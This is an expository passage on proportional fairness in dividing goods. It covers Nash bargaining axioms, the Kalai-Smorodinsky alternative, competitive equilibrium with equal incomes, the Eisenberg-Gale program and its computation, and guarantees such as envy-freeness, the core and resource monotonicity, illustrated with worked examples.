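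Dropping symmetry allows unequal weights, and Kıbrıs notes that the other three axioms lead to the weighted products. Dropping Pareto optimality adds only the pointless rule in the second row. By symmetry, the rule picks some point (s, s) in the triangle. If both scales shrink by the factor s, invariance gives (s², s²) in the smaller triangle. But the smaller triangle lies inside the original and contains (s, s), so by independence the rule must pick (s, s) there too. Hence s² = s, and s is 0 or 1.

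The rules in the last two rows violate independence. Suppose a new regulation prevents Ben from getting a value above 0.6. Neither rule gave him more than that, so their old choices are still available. But Ben's best possible value falls from 1 to 0.6, and both rules depend on it. The scaled sum is now 0.9 + 0.4/0.6 ≈ 1.57 at (0.9, 0.4) and 0.6 + 0.6/0.6 = 1.6 at (0.6, 0.6), so the scaled-sum rule moves to (0.6, 0.6) and Ben gains from the cap. Equal relative gains moves to about (0.79, 0.47), where each player gets 79% of their best possible value, and Ben loses. The greatest product stays at (0.75, 0.5).

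### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Independence is the most disputed of Nash's four conditions. In this example, the alternatives that the cap removes may be relevant. Before the cap, Ben could have hoped for everything. Afterwards he can hope for at most 0.6, while Ann can still hope for 1, and one might well think that a fair compromise should take this into account.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) gives four axioms for two people that lead to the rule of equal relative gains. Three are Nash's, and the fourth replaces his independence axiom with individual monotonicity. This requires that if the set of possible outcomes expands and one person's best value stays the same, the other person should not end up worse off.

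Nash's rule violates this axiom. Suppose Ann valued good A at 0.6 and good B at 0.4, and Ben valued them at 0.4 and 0.6. The PF allocation would give A to Ann and B to Ben, for a value of 0.6 each. The utility set would have its upper corner at (0.6, 0.6) and lie entirely inside the utility set of the actual example. The players therefore have more options in the actual example, and each still has a best value of 1, but Ben's PF value drops from 0.6 to 0.5. The equal-relative-gains rule gives (0.6, 0.6) in both cases.

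This is a drawback, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule doesn't protect people from losing when there are more goods to share. Moulin describes two people, Jones and Smith, who mix cocktails from liquors A and B. From amounts a and b, Jones gets a value of min(2a, b) and Smith gets min(a, 2b). With 12 units of each liquor, both rules give 8 to each person. If 12 more units of B are added, only A is scarce, and the greatest product gives Jones 12 and Smith 6, so the extra supply makes Smith worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which equalises relative gains, also gives 12 and 6, because Jones's best possible value has doubled to 24 while Smith's is still 12. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) confirms that with two people and one good, neither rule makes anyone lose from extra supply, and that this protection weakens beyond that case. A rule that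 equalises values keeps Smith at 8, but only by leaving the extra liquor unused, and it isn't scale-free.

Nash defended independence by arguing that agreements should be consistent. If two people would settle on a point when many outcomes are open, they should also be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other outcomes. The promise leaves them with a smaller set but gives them no reason to change their minds. Independence is also practical, because people seldom know exactly which extreme outcomes are possible, and a rule that depends on those outcomes bases the division on facts that are hard to establish.

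Moulin gives an example where the intuition depends on what the numbers represent. Two patients share 10 grams of vitamin X and 10 grams of vitamin Y, and each makes one unit of a compound they need from a gram of either. Maximizing the product and equalizing relative gains both give them 10 units each. Tests then show that one patient makes only half a unit from a gram of Y. Both can still get 10 units if that patient takes all the X. Maximizing the product gives this outcome, but equalizing relative gains now gives the healthier patient 11.4 units and the other 8.6. That looks harsh if the patients need the compound. Moulin finds it more plausible if the goods are meals at two restaurants and one diner merely dislikes the second.

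With three or more players, equalizing relative gains can waste goods. Suppose two players want only good A and a third wants only good B. The first two can't both have more than half of their best value, so equality gives the third player half of good B and wastes the rest. The PF allocation gives her all of it. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, solves this by making the smallest relative gain as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. But Imai's axioms include a form of independence, restricted to cases where the players' best values don't change, so this alternative to Nash keeps part of the axiom it was meant to replace.

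### Ranking every allocation

Nash's theorem picks out a winner and leaves the other allocations unranked. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura (1979) extended the idea to a full ranking. They start from a state x₀ that is among the worst imaginable for everybody and measure each person's welfare as a gain from it. If uᵢ is person i's utility, state x scores

Σᵢ log[uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(x₀)],

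and a higher score is better. They derive this formula from Pareto optimality, equal treatment of individuals, continuity and a different independence condition. Under theirs, the ranking of two states depends only on how people compare those two states and x₀, including gambles among the three.

Moulin reports a closely related result that only ranking outcomes by their product treats players alike, places an outcome higher when any player gains, and is unaffected by rescaling any player's values. The two-player case is easy to prove. Take (0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6), which both have the product 0.36, and suppose such a ranking puts (0.9, 0.4) higher. Multiply Ann's values by 2/3 and Ben's by 3/2. The ranking must now put (0.6, 0.6) above (0.4, 0.9). But (0.4, 0.9) is (0.9, 0.4) with the players swapped, so (0.6, 0.6) must also rank above (0.9, 0.4), which is a contradiction. Assuming that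 (0.6, 0.6) ranks higher leads to a contradiction in the same way, so the two must tie. By the same argument, any two outcomes with equal products tie, and an outcome with a larger product always ranks higher.

For divisible goods, the obvious worst state is the one where nobody receives anything. In other problems, the worst state can be harder to choose. Moulin considers a town that must place a swimming pool somewhere along a road one mile long. Each resident's utility could be set to zero for a pool one mile away, or for a pool at the end of the road farthest from her house. Both choices seem reasonable, and they can lead to very different locations for the pool.

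### Should intensity count?

With a single good and linear valuations vᵢ(x) = wᵢxᵢ, the objective is

Σᵢ log wᵢ + Σᵢ log xᵢ.

The first sum is a constant, so the PF allocation gives every player 1/n of the good. This holds whether Ann values the good a hundred times as much as Ben or a hundredth as much.

Scale-freeness seems wrong when the utilities measure something real. Suppose two patients share 12 grams of a vitamin, and a gram produces one unit of a compound in the first patient and half a unit in the second. Proportional fairness gives them 6 grams each, for 6 units and 3. Someone who wants the greatest total would give all 12 grams to the first patient, while someone who wants equal health would give 8 grams to the second, for 4 units each. Both would depart from equal shares, in opposite directions, because of the difference in metabolism, which proportional fairness ignores.

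The case for ignoring intensity is much stronger when the numbers express tastes. In another of Moulin's examples, colleagues share a radio and each likes exactly one station. Maximizing the product of their utilities gives each station airtime in proportion to its number of fans. Maximizing the sum instead would let a few people keep the radio on their station all day by claiming to love it enough, and nobody could check their claim.

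The rule does partly reflect strength of preference. Ann gets most of good A because she values it far more than good B. But the rule doesn't compare Ann's numbers with Ben's, and with only one good, she has nothing she could give up to show how much she wants it.

Money would change this. Suppose good A is the only good and is worth 18 dollars to Ann and 6 to Ben. Nash showed that when money can serve as the measure of utility for both people, his solution gives them equal money profits. Ann would take the whole good and pay Ben 9 dollars, so each would gain 9. Without money, each gets half of the good, which is still worth 9 dollars to Ann but only 3 to Ben.

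If a difference in need is real and verifiable, weights can reintroduce it. Weighting the second patient twice as heavily as the first would give her 8 of the 12 grams.

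## The link to competitive equilibrium with equal incomes

When there are several goods, players can show how much they want one by giving up some of another, and a market organizes such exchanges. Suppose the divider gives every player the same amount of token money, sets a price for each good, and lets the players buy what they want with their money. If the purchases add up to exactly the available supply, economists call the outcome a competitive equilibrium with equal incomes (CEEI). When valuations are concave and homogeneous, the CEEI allocations are exactly the proportionally fair ones.

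### The definition

Each player has a budget of 1. Nonnegative prices p₁, …, pₘ and an allocation x* form a CEEI if they meet three conditions.

1. Nobody overspends: Σⱼ pⱼx*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every player i.
2. Everybody has a best affordable bundle: no bundle that costs at most 1 is worth more to player i than x*ᵢ.
3. The market clears: Σᵢ x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every good j, with equality if pⱼ > 0.

Chen, Jiang and So (2025), in *Accelerated Price Adjustment for Fisher Markets with Exact Recovery of Competitive Equilibrium*, give the same definition for budgets of any size. A market with fixed budgets and fixed supply is called a Fisher market, after the economist Irving Fisher. Goktas, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2021), in *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria*, mention that Fisher computed equilibrium prices with a hydraulic machine in the 1890s.

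In the second condition, a player considers every bundle she can pay for, including bundles larger than the supply, so only the prices limit her demand. The tokens are worthless after the sale, so she has no reason to save any.

### Prices for Ann and Ben

Ann values good A at 0.9 and good B at 0.1, and Ben values them at 0.6 and 0.4. Both will spend their whole budget, so the goods can sell out only if their prices total 2 tokens. The table lists four such pairs of prices. A player's best value is the most value she can get for 1 token at those prices.

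| Price of A | Price of B | Ann's best value | Ben's best value | Demand for A | Demand for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.83 to 1.67 | 0 to 1.25 |
| 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 1.43 |

When A costs less than 1.2, both players want only A. Just above 1.2, Ben switches entirely to B, and some of A goes unsold. At prices of 1.2 and 0.8, Ann gets 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 of value per token from A and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 from B, so she buys only A. Ben gets 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 per token from A and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 from B, so any mixture is equally good for him.

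Ann therefore spends her 1 token on A and gets 1/1.2 = 5/6 of it. Ben spends 0.2 on the remaining sixth of A and 0.8 on all of B. This is the PF allocation, which gives Ann a value of 0.75 and Ben a value of 0.5.

The first theorem about this market came from a 1959 paper on horse racing by Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale. They studied pari-mutuel betting, where all the stakes go into a pool and those who backed the winner share it in proportion to their stakes. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (2012) describes their model as a method of pooling people's subjective probabilities. Goods A and B correspond to two horses, and a player's fraction of a good corresponds to the fraction of the pool that she collects if that horse wins. Suppose Ann thinks A has a 90% chance of winning and Ben thinks it has a 60% chance. If each bets 1 token, the equilibrium has 1.2 tokens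 on A and 0.8 on B, so the track's odds imply a 60% chance that A wins.

Ann bets 1 token and expects to collect 75% of the 2-token pool, or 1.5 tokens. Ben expects to get exactly his 1 token back and doesn't mind how he splits his stake, because the odds match his own opinion.

### Why equal incomes?

CEEI equalizes purchasing power instead of bundles or values. All players have the same budget and face the same prices, so they choose from the same list of bundles. If Ann ends up with most of A and Ben with all of B, it is because they chose differently. Each could have bought the other's bundle, so neither prefers it. A player who wants what everybody else wants has to pay more for it, and so gets less of everything else.

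Starting with an equal split of every good is equivalent to starting with equal budgets, so people who trade from that split at market prices reach a CEEI. Suppose Ann and Ben each own half of each good and can trade at prices of 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Each of them owns goods worth 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 token. Ann sells her half of B for 0.4 and buys another third of A, which brings her share of A to 5/6.

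Two papers from the 1970s made the idea prominent in economics. Hal Varian (1974) showed that a market with equal incomes produces Pareto optimal allocations in which nobody prefers anybody else's bundle. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) used token money to assign people to positions, such as jobs, when each person must get exactly one. Everyone receives the same budget and buys probabilities of getting each position, and a lottery then decides who gets what. This turns indivisible positions into divisible goods. However, each person's probabilities must add up to 1, so nobody can scale a bundle up or down, and the equivalence with proportional fairness doesn't hold in their market.

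Governments and universities have tried similar schemes. Cole and colleagues describe how Czechoslovakia privatized state firms in the early 1990s. Any eligible citizen could buy 1,000 vouchers for 1,000 crowns, about 35 dollars, to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. More than 90% took part. The government wanted to distribute the shares fairly and find out what the firms were worth, and an equilibrium with equal budgets would provide both an allocation and prices. Kroer (2024), in *AI, Games, and Markets*, explains how a university can give students equal budgets of "funny money" for seats in popular courses. Because seats are indivisible, such a system can only approximate a CEEI.

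### From the greatest product to prices

Eisenberg and Gale proved the equivalence for linear valuations. Cole and colleagues credit Eisenberg's 1961 paper with the extension to homogeneous ones. The proof starts from an optimization problem now called the Eisenberg-Gale program:

maximize Σᵢ log vᵢ(xᵢ)
subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every good j, and xᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every player i and good j.

This maximization also defines the allocation with the greatest product of values. It contains no prices and, as lecture slides from MIT point out, no budget constraint. The prices and the budget constraint both emerge from the limits on supply.

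Assume for the moment that the valuations are smooth. Because the objective is concave and the limits are linear, a standard result in optimization (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions) gives an exact test for a maximum. A feasible allocation x is optimal if and only if there is a number pⱼ ≥ 0 for each good, called its multiplier, such that

(a) (∂vᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ) / vᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ pⱼ for every player i and good j, with equality if xᵢⱼ > 0, and
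(b) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every good j with pⱼ > 0.

The left side of (a) is player i's proportional gain per extra unit of good j. At the optimum, this gain is the same for every player who has some of the good, and no player without any has a higher gain. Otherwise, moving a little of the good to a player with a higher gain would increase the sum of logarithms. The multiplier pⱼ equals this common gain, so it measures how much a little more of good j would add to the objective.

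If we treat the multipliers as prices, condition (b) is the market-clearing condition. We still have to show that each player can afford her bundle but not a better one.

**Each player spends exactly 1.** Multiply both sides of (a) by xᵢⱼ. The two sides are now equal in every case, since both are zero if the player has none of the good. Adding up over the goods gives

Σⱼ pⱼxᵢⱼ = [Σⱼ xᵢⱼ·∂vᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ] / vᵢ(xᵢ).

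The left side is what player i spends. For the right side, we need Euler's identity, which holds for any smooth function that is homogeneous of degree one:

Σⱼ xⱼ·∂v/∂xⱼ = v(x).

Differentiating v(f·x) = f·v(x) with respect to f and setting f = 1 gives Euler's identity. By this identity, the numerator on the right is vᵢ(xᵢ), so player i spends exactly 1.

This step needs homogeneity. The program doesn't include budgets, so only Euler's identity guarantees that everyone spends the same amount. *Approximating Nash Social Welfare under Rado Valuations* (2020) shows that concavity alone guarantees only that nobody spends more than 1.

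**Each player has a best affordable bundle.** Let y be any bundle that costs at most 1. A concave function never rises above its tangent plane, so

vᵢ(y) ≤ vᵢ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ (∂vᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ)·(yⱼ − xᵢⱼ) = Σⱼ (∂vᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ)·yⱼ ≤ vᵢ(xᵢ)·Σⱼ pⱼyⱼ ≤ vᵢ(xᵢ).

The equality is Euler's identity again, the next step uses (a), and the last step holds because y costs at most 1. So player i can't afford anything better than xᵢ, and the allocation is a CEEI.

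Leontief valuations have kinks, where the partial derivatives don't exist. At a kink, the proof instead uses the slopes of a plane that touches the graph of the valuation at xᵢ and is nowhere below it. Euler's identity still holds for these slopes because the graph of a homogeneous valuation contains the line from the origin through the point of contact, and a plane that touches the graph there without going below it must contain that line too.

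In Massoulié's network with two links and three users, for example, each link has a price of 1.5. At the PF data rates, each user of a single link pays 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, and the user of both links pays 3 × 1/3 = 1.

### From prices to proportional fairness

For the converse, suppose that prices p and an allocation x* form a CEEI. Every player's value is then positive, since she can afford at least a small amount of some bundle she values. Let x′ be any other feasible allocation, and let cᵢ be the cost of player i's bundle in x′ at prices p.

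If cᵢ is positive, then the bundle x′ᵢ/cᵢ costs exactly 1, so player i could have bought it. By homogeneity it is worth vᵢ(x′ᵢ)/cᵢ to her. This can't be more than vᵢ(x*ᵢ), because x*ᵢ is a best affordable bundle, and therefore

vᵢ(x′ᵢ) / vᵢ(x*ᵢ) ≤ cᵢ.

If cᵢ is zero, she could afford any multiple of x′ᵢ, so x′ᵢ must be worth nothing to her, and the inequality still holds. Adding up over the players gives

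Σᵢ vᵢ(x′ᵢ)/vᵢ(x*ᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ cᵢ ≤ Σⱼ pⱼ ≤ n.

The second inequality holds because x′ hands out at most one unit of each good. For the third, recall that every good with a positive price sells out in the equilibrium, so the prices add up to what the players spend, which is at most n. The result is the PF condition in its ratio form, so x* is proportionally fair. (Concavity played no part in this half of the proof.)

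By the key inequality, a bundle is worth at most its cost in tokens times the player's PF value. If Ann had all of A and Ben had all of B, their bundles would cost 1.2 and 0.8 tokens. Ann's value would be 0.9, exactly 1.2 times her PF value of 0.75, and Ben's would be 0.4, exactly 0.8 times his PF value of 0.5.

The equivalence also shows that an equilibrium exists in this market, because some allocation maximizes the product of the players' values and its multipliers are equilibrium prices. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that equilibrium prices exist in a much more general economy, but their proof gives no method for finding them.

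Are the prices unique? For linear valuations they are, provided that somebody values each good, as *Matching Markets* (2021) states. The reason is that condition (a) gives a formula for them:

pⱼ = maxᵢ wᵢⱼ / vᵢ(x*),

where wᵢⱼ is player i's value for the whole of good j. The PF values are unique, so these prices are too. *Statistical Inference for Fisher Market Equilibrium* (2022) reads the formula as an auction in which each player divides all her values by a constant and each good goes to the highest bidder. Ann would bid 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 for A and 0.1/0.75 ≈ 0.13 for B, and Ben would bid 1.2 and 0.8. They tie for A and share it, while Ben wins B.

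With other valuations there can be many equilibrium prices. If two players both have the Leontief valuation min(a, b), each gets half of both goods, and any two prices that total 2 support this division. Neither player would buy one good without the other, so only the price of the pair matters.

### What the prices are good for

A player's weight in the PF condition is her budget. If log vᵢ has weight bᵢ in the program, the same derivation shows that player i spends exactly bᵢ. Doubling every budget only doubles the prices.

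Suppose Ann has 2 tokens and Ben has 1. Ann spends both of hers on A and Ben buys B, so the prices are 2 and 1, and Ann and Ben get values of 0.9 and 0.4. We saw earlier that this allocation stays the same as long as Ann's weight is between 1.5 and 9 times Ben's. Within that range, Ann spends any extra tokens on A, so its price rises with her budget. If she had fewer than 1.5 tokens, A would be cheap enough for Ben to want some of it too. With more than 9, she would start to buy B as well, because A would cost more than nine times as much.

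The prices also serve as a certificate that an allocation is proportionally fair, even when there are too many players to draw the utility set. With linear valuations, it is enough to check that

wᵢⱼ ≤ pⱼ·vᵢ(x*) for every player i and good j,

and that the prices add up to at most n. For Ann, this means that 0.9 ≤ 1.2 × 0.75 and 0.1 ≤ 0.8 × 0.75. For Ben, it means that 0.6 ≤ 1.2 × 0.5 and 0.4 ≤ 0.8 × 0.5. All four are true, and the prices add up to 2, so the allocation is proportionally fair. Players can also do the checking themselves without revealing their valuations to each other. Each one only has to ask whether she could have bought something better at the posted prices.

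Any prices that total n give an upper bound on the product of the players' values, even if they are not equilibrium prices. Let Vᵢ be the greatest value that player i could buy with 1 token at these prices. A bundle that costs cᵢ is worth at most cᵢVᵢ to her. The costs of all the bundles in an allocation total at most n, so their product is at most 1 by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. Hence the product of values in any allocation is at most V₁·V₂·…·Vₙ.

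In the table of trial prices, this bound is 0.54 in the first row, about 0.45 in the second, 0.375 in the third and about 0.40 in the last. The bound is lowest at the equilibrium prices, where it equals the PF product. If an allocation has a product of 0.37 and some prices give a bound of 0.38, the product can therefore be improved by at most 0.01. Finding the prices with the lowest bound is the dual of the Eisenberg-Gale program. Goktas and colleagues derived a general form of the dual for all continuous, concave, homogeneous valuations.

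Finally, prices can explain changes in an allocation that otherwise look odd. In Moulin's cocktail example, adding 12 units of liquor B lowered Smith's value from 8 to 6. Before the addition, a unit of either liquor cost 1/12 of a token, and Jones, who needs twice as much B as A, spent two thirds of his budget on B.

With the extra units, there is more B than anybody can use, and its price falls to zero. Jones and Smith now both spend their whole budgets on A, so its price doubles. Smith can afford only 6 units of A instead of 8, because Jones no longer has to pay for B and has more money to spend on A.

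The market interpretation assumes that players take prices as given. This isn't realistic with only two players, because Ben's choices strongly affect the price of A. The assumption is easier to defend in large markets, where *PDHCG* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against misreporting among the advantages of CEEI.

### Computing the allocation

General methods for convex optimization can solve the Eisenberg-Gale program efficiently, which is unusual for market equilibria. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) lists results showing that in many other markets even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard to compute, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known. These include Fisher markets where a player's returns from each good diminish in steps. For linear valuations, there are also combinatorial algorithms, which adjust prices and purchases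 in discrete steps until the market clears exactly. According to Liu and colleagues, the running time of the first such algorithm, from 2002, grows with the eighth power of the number of buyers, so doubling the number of buyers multiplies the running time by 256. A later method, which moves through the interior of the set of feasible allocations, reduced the growth to the fourth power, so doubling the number of buyers multiplies the running time by 16.

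A market can also reach the equilibrium through what Léon Walras called tâtonnement, or groping, in which the price of a good rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand. Each adjustment is a downhill step on the dual problem, whose slope is supply minus demand. With linear valuations, however, the prices can keep jumping back and forth around the equilibrium, because near prices of 1.2 and 0.8 a tiny change makes Ben move his whole budget from one good to the other. Chen and colleagues fixed this with a faster method that anticipates excess demand, and a procedure that turns sufficiently good approximate prices into exact ones. For example, if the approximate prices show that Ben must buy both goods, then A must cost exactly 1.5 times as much as B, and since the prices total 2, they must be 1.2 and 0.8.

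In proportional response, another simple process, each player divides her budget into bids, and the bidders share each good in proportion to their bids. In each later round, she bids on each good in proportion to the value she just received from it. If Ann and Ben start by bidding their values, they get 0.56 each, as we saw earlier. After two more rounds, their values are about 0.68 and 0.54, and they approach 0.75 and 0.5 as the rounds continue.

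The newest solvers run on graphics processors (GPUs) and handle markets with millions of buyers. Liu and colleagues solved random linear markets with 10 million buyers and 4,000 goods in about 590 seconds on one GPU, with a relative error of 0.01%. They also built a market with 2.6 million customers and 27,000 products from a month of data from the Chinese retailer JD.com, and solved it in about 20 minutes. They used clicks as a proxy for the customers' values, and the budgets were random instead of equal. *GPU-Accelerated Conic Quadratic Programming with Local Linear Convergence under Strict Complementarity* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports solving a market with 10 million buyers in 232 seconds on one GPU and 34 seconds on eight. Those buyers valued unspent money and could keep it, so the problem was closely related to the Eisenberg-Gale program, but its solution was not a CEEI.

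## What proportional fairness assures each player and group

Under concave, homogeneous valuations, every player gets at least 1/n of her value for all the goods, nobody prefers anyone else's bundle, and no group could do better by leaving with its share of the supply. Each guarantee follows from applying the PF condition to the right alternative allocation. Increasing the supply never makes a player worse off when valuations are linear, but it can when goods are complements.

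### At least 1/n of the total

Let x* be a PF allocation, and compare it with the alternative that gives player i everything. All the other players then have a ratio of zero, so the bound on the sum of the ratios becomes

vᵢ(everything) / vᵢ(x*) ≤ n.

Player i therefore gets at least 1/n of her value for all the goods, a property called proportionality. If the players have weights bₖ, the same comparison shows that she gets at least bᵢ/Σₖbₖ of that value.

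Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions*, prove this for linear valuations using the product of the players' values. If a player has less than 1/n of her total, the divider can raise the product by taking back the same small fraction of every bundle and giving her everything he collects. At (0.9, 0.4), for example, Ben has less than half of his total. Taking back a tenth of both bundles and giving it all to Ben changes the values to (0.81, 0.46), which raises the product from 0.36 to about 0.373.

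In the PF allocation, Ann gets 0.75 and Ben gets 0.5, so he gains nothing over the equal split. At the equilibrium prices, anything he buys with his token is worth 0.5 to him, so Ann gets all the benefit from trade.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, give a more extreme case. Each of three players wants a different good and no other, and a fourth player likes all three goods equally. The table shows what fraction of her best possible value each player gets.

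| Rule | Each single-minded player | Flexible player |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Equal relative gains | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The flexible player gets the bare minimum, and Bogomolnaia and Moulin accept the objection that the rule gives her nothing for her flexibility. But they think equal relative gains is too generous to her, because it gives her half of every good when an equal share would be a quarter. That can't happen in a CEEI, because 1/n of every good costs a player's whole budget of 1 token, so nobody can afford more than 1/n of every good.

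### Envy

An allocation is envy-free if no player values another player's bundle above her own. Every PF allocation with equal weights is envy-free, because each bundle costs at most 1 token and every player had 1 token to spend. Ann values Ben's bundle at 0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 = 0.25, below her own 0.75. Ben values Ann's at 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, the same as his own.

We can also prove this without prices. If we give player j's whole bundle to player i, the ratio for j drops to zero and the other n − 2 players keep a ratio of 1. By the PF condition, player i's ratio is then at most 2, so the extra bundle can at most double her value. For concave, homogeneous valuations, two bundles together are worth at least the sum of their separate values. So j's bundle can't be worth more to i than her own.

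Unequal weights break the guarantee, because a player with a bigger budget can buy bundles that the others can't afford. If Ann has twice Ben's weight, she gets all of good A and he gets all of good B. Ben values her bundle at 0.6 and his own at 0.4. The argument without prices still limits how much he can envy her:

vᵢ(x*ⱼ) / vᵢ(x*ᵢ) ≤ bⱼ / bᵢ.

Here the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 2. If Ann's weight of 2 stands for two people who share her bundle equally, Ben doesn't envy either of them, since half of good A is worth only 0.3 to him.

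With three or more players, a proportional division can still leave some players envious. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, 2015) gives an example with five people and three goods. Alice values the goods at 0.4, 0.6 and 0, Bob values them at 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and the other three want only the last good. Imai's version of equal relative gains gives the first good to Alice, the second to Bob, and a third of the last good to each of the others. Everybody gets more than a fifth of their total, but Alice envies Bob because she has 0.4 and values his good at 0.6. The PF allocation moves a sixth of Bob's good to Alice. She then has 0.5 and values the five sixths that Bob keeps at 0.5, so she no longer envies him.

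### Groups that could leave

In *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues say that none of the n users sharing a computing cluster should be worse off than if they ran their own cluster with 1/n of the resources. We can ask the same for groups. Suppose s of the n players leave together and take a fraction s/n of every good. They have a reason to leave if they can divide these goods so that none of them is worse off than before and at least one is better off. An allocation is in the core if no group has such a reason.

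Every PF allocation is in the core. To prove it, suppose that a group S has found such a division y of its fraction s/n of the goods. Multiply every bundle in y by n/s. The enlarged bundles use no more than the full supply, so they form a feasible allocation in which everyone outside S gets nothing. By homogeneity, each member's value also grows by the factor n/s. Each member's ratio of new to old value is now at least n/s, and at least one member's ratio is greater. Adding up over the s members gives

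Σᵢ∈S (n/s)·vᵢ(yᵢ)/vᵢ(x*) > s · (n/s) = n,

which contradicts the PF condition.

For a group of one, this guarantee is again proportionality, and for the group of all n players it is Pareto optimality. If players have different weights, a group's share of the goods is its share of the total weight, and the proof is otherwise the same.

Groups larger than one player but smaller than the whole matter too. In the example with three single-minded players and one flexible player, equal relative gains gives everybody half of their best value. That allocation is Pareto optimal, proportional and envy-free. However, the three single-minded players could leave with three quarters of every good, and each would then have 0.75 instead of 0.5. So the allocation isn't in the core, and the flexible player's extra share comes at the expense of the other three.

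*The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) credits a 1992 paper by Berliant and coauthors with showing that the allocation with the greatest product of players' values is group envy-free, meaning that no group would gain by swapping its goods for those of another group of the same size, however it divided them among its members. For homogeneous valuations, we can show this by counting tokens. A bundle that matches a player's PF value costs at least 1 token, and a bundle that exceeds it costs more. To gain from a swap, a group of s players would therefore need goods costing more than s tokens, but any other group of s players holds goods costing at most s.

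### More goods, fewer players

All the guarantees so far concern a single division. Now suppose the supply or the set of players changes and the divider applies the same rule again. A rule is resource-monotonic if no player loses when there are more goods to share, and population-monotonic if no remaining player loses when another leaves. In both definitions, a player loses only if the value she receives falls. If the value she places on all the goods doubles and the value she receives rises by half, she has gained, even though she now receives a smaller fraction of the total.

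If a rule isn't resource-monotonic, some players have an incentive to destroy goods or to keep quiet about new ones. Cut and choose has this problem. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai describe a strip of riverbank that Alice cuts into two pieces of equal value to her, after which Bob chooses one. When new land becomes available at the eastern end, Alice moves her cut east, through the part that Bob likes best, and his value drops from about 7.5 to 6.1.

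Some indirect evidence also suggests that people care about monotonicity. Under earlier rules for distributing seats in the US House of Representatives, a state could lose a seat because the House got bigger. After several such paradoxes, Congress adopted a method that avoids them, even though it can violate a basic guarantee of proportional representation. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai take this as a sign that monotonicity matters as much as proportionality, though they know of no experiment that tests how people weigh the two against each other.

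### Linear valuations

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai proved that the greatest product is both resource-monotonic and population-monotonic in cake-cutting, where the players divide one good whose parts differ. They assume that valuations are additive, so a piece is worth the sum of its parts. A cake made of a few uniform sections is equivalent to a set of divisible goods with linear valuations, so the result applies to Ann and Ben. (Ben's PF value fell from 0.6 to 0.5 in an earlier example, but there the players' valuations changed and the supply of goods did not.)

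Adding goods never raises the price of an old good. Suppose that it does for some old goods, and that k players buy some of these goods at the new prices. These players must get their best value per token there. At the old prices, these goods were cheaper and all the other old goods cost at least as much as they do now, so the k players must have spent their whole budgets on these goods. The goods therefore used to cost at least k tokens in total. They now cost at most k, since only these k players buy them, which contradicts the assumption that their prices rose.

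Because no old price goes up, every player can still afford her old bundle, and so nobody is worse off.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin independently proved that proportional fairness is resource monotonic for divisible goods and compared it with equal relative gains. In their example, three players share three goods, and each player values a different good at 3 and the other two at 1. Both rules give every player her favourite. Then a fourth good arrives, worth 4 to the second and third players and nothing to the first.

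| Player | Before | After, proportional fairness | After, equal relative gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 | 2.80 |
| Second | 3 | 5 | 5.03 |
| Third | 3 | 5 | 5.03 |

Proportional fairness splits the new good between the two players who want it. Equal relative gains also takes part of the first player's good away from her, so she loses value when a good she doesn't want arrives. This happens because the others' totals have risen from 5 to 9, so a value of 5 is only 56% of what they could have, while her 3 is still 60%.

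Population monotonicity follows from resource monotonicity. If a player leaves and takes her bundle, the remaining players' bundles are still an equilibrium at the same prices. Returning her bundle then amounts to adding goods, so by resource monotonicity none of the remaining players loses. Cole and colleagues prove the same result for linear valuations by a different argument.

### Singling out the product

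Many allocation rules maximize the sum Σᵢ w(vᵢ(x)) for some increasing function w. Taking w(v) = v maximizes the sum of values, and taking w(v) = log v maximizes their product. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai asked which of these rules are both proportional and resource-monotonic.

If the rule uses the players' values as they are, without scaling, it is resource-monotonic exactly when w is concave. Many functions pass this test, but proportionality rules out all of them except the logarithm. To see why, suppose that two players share one good, which is worth 2a to one of them and 2b to the other. Proportionality requires an equal split, with values a and b. At the maximum, moving a little of the good in either direction must not help, so

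a·w′(a) = b·w′(b).

This has to hold for all positive a and b, so x·w′(x) is constant and w must be a logarithm, apart from a constant factor and an added constant.

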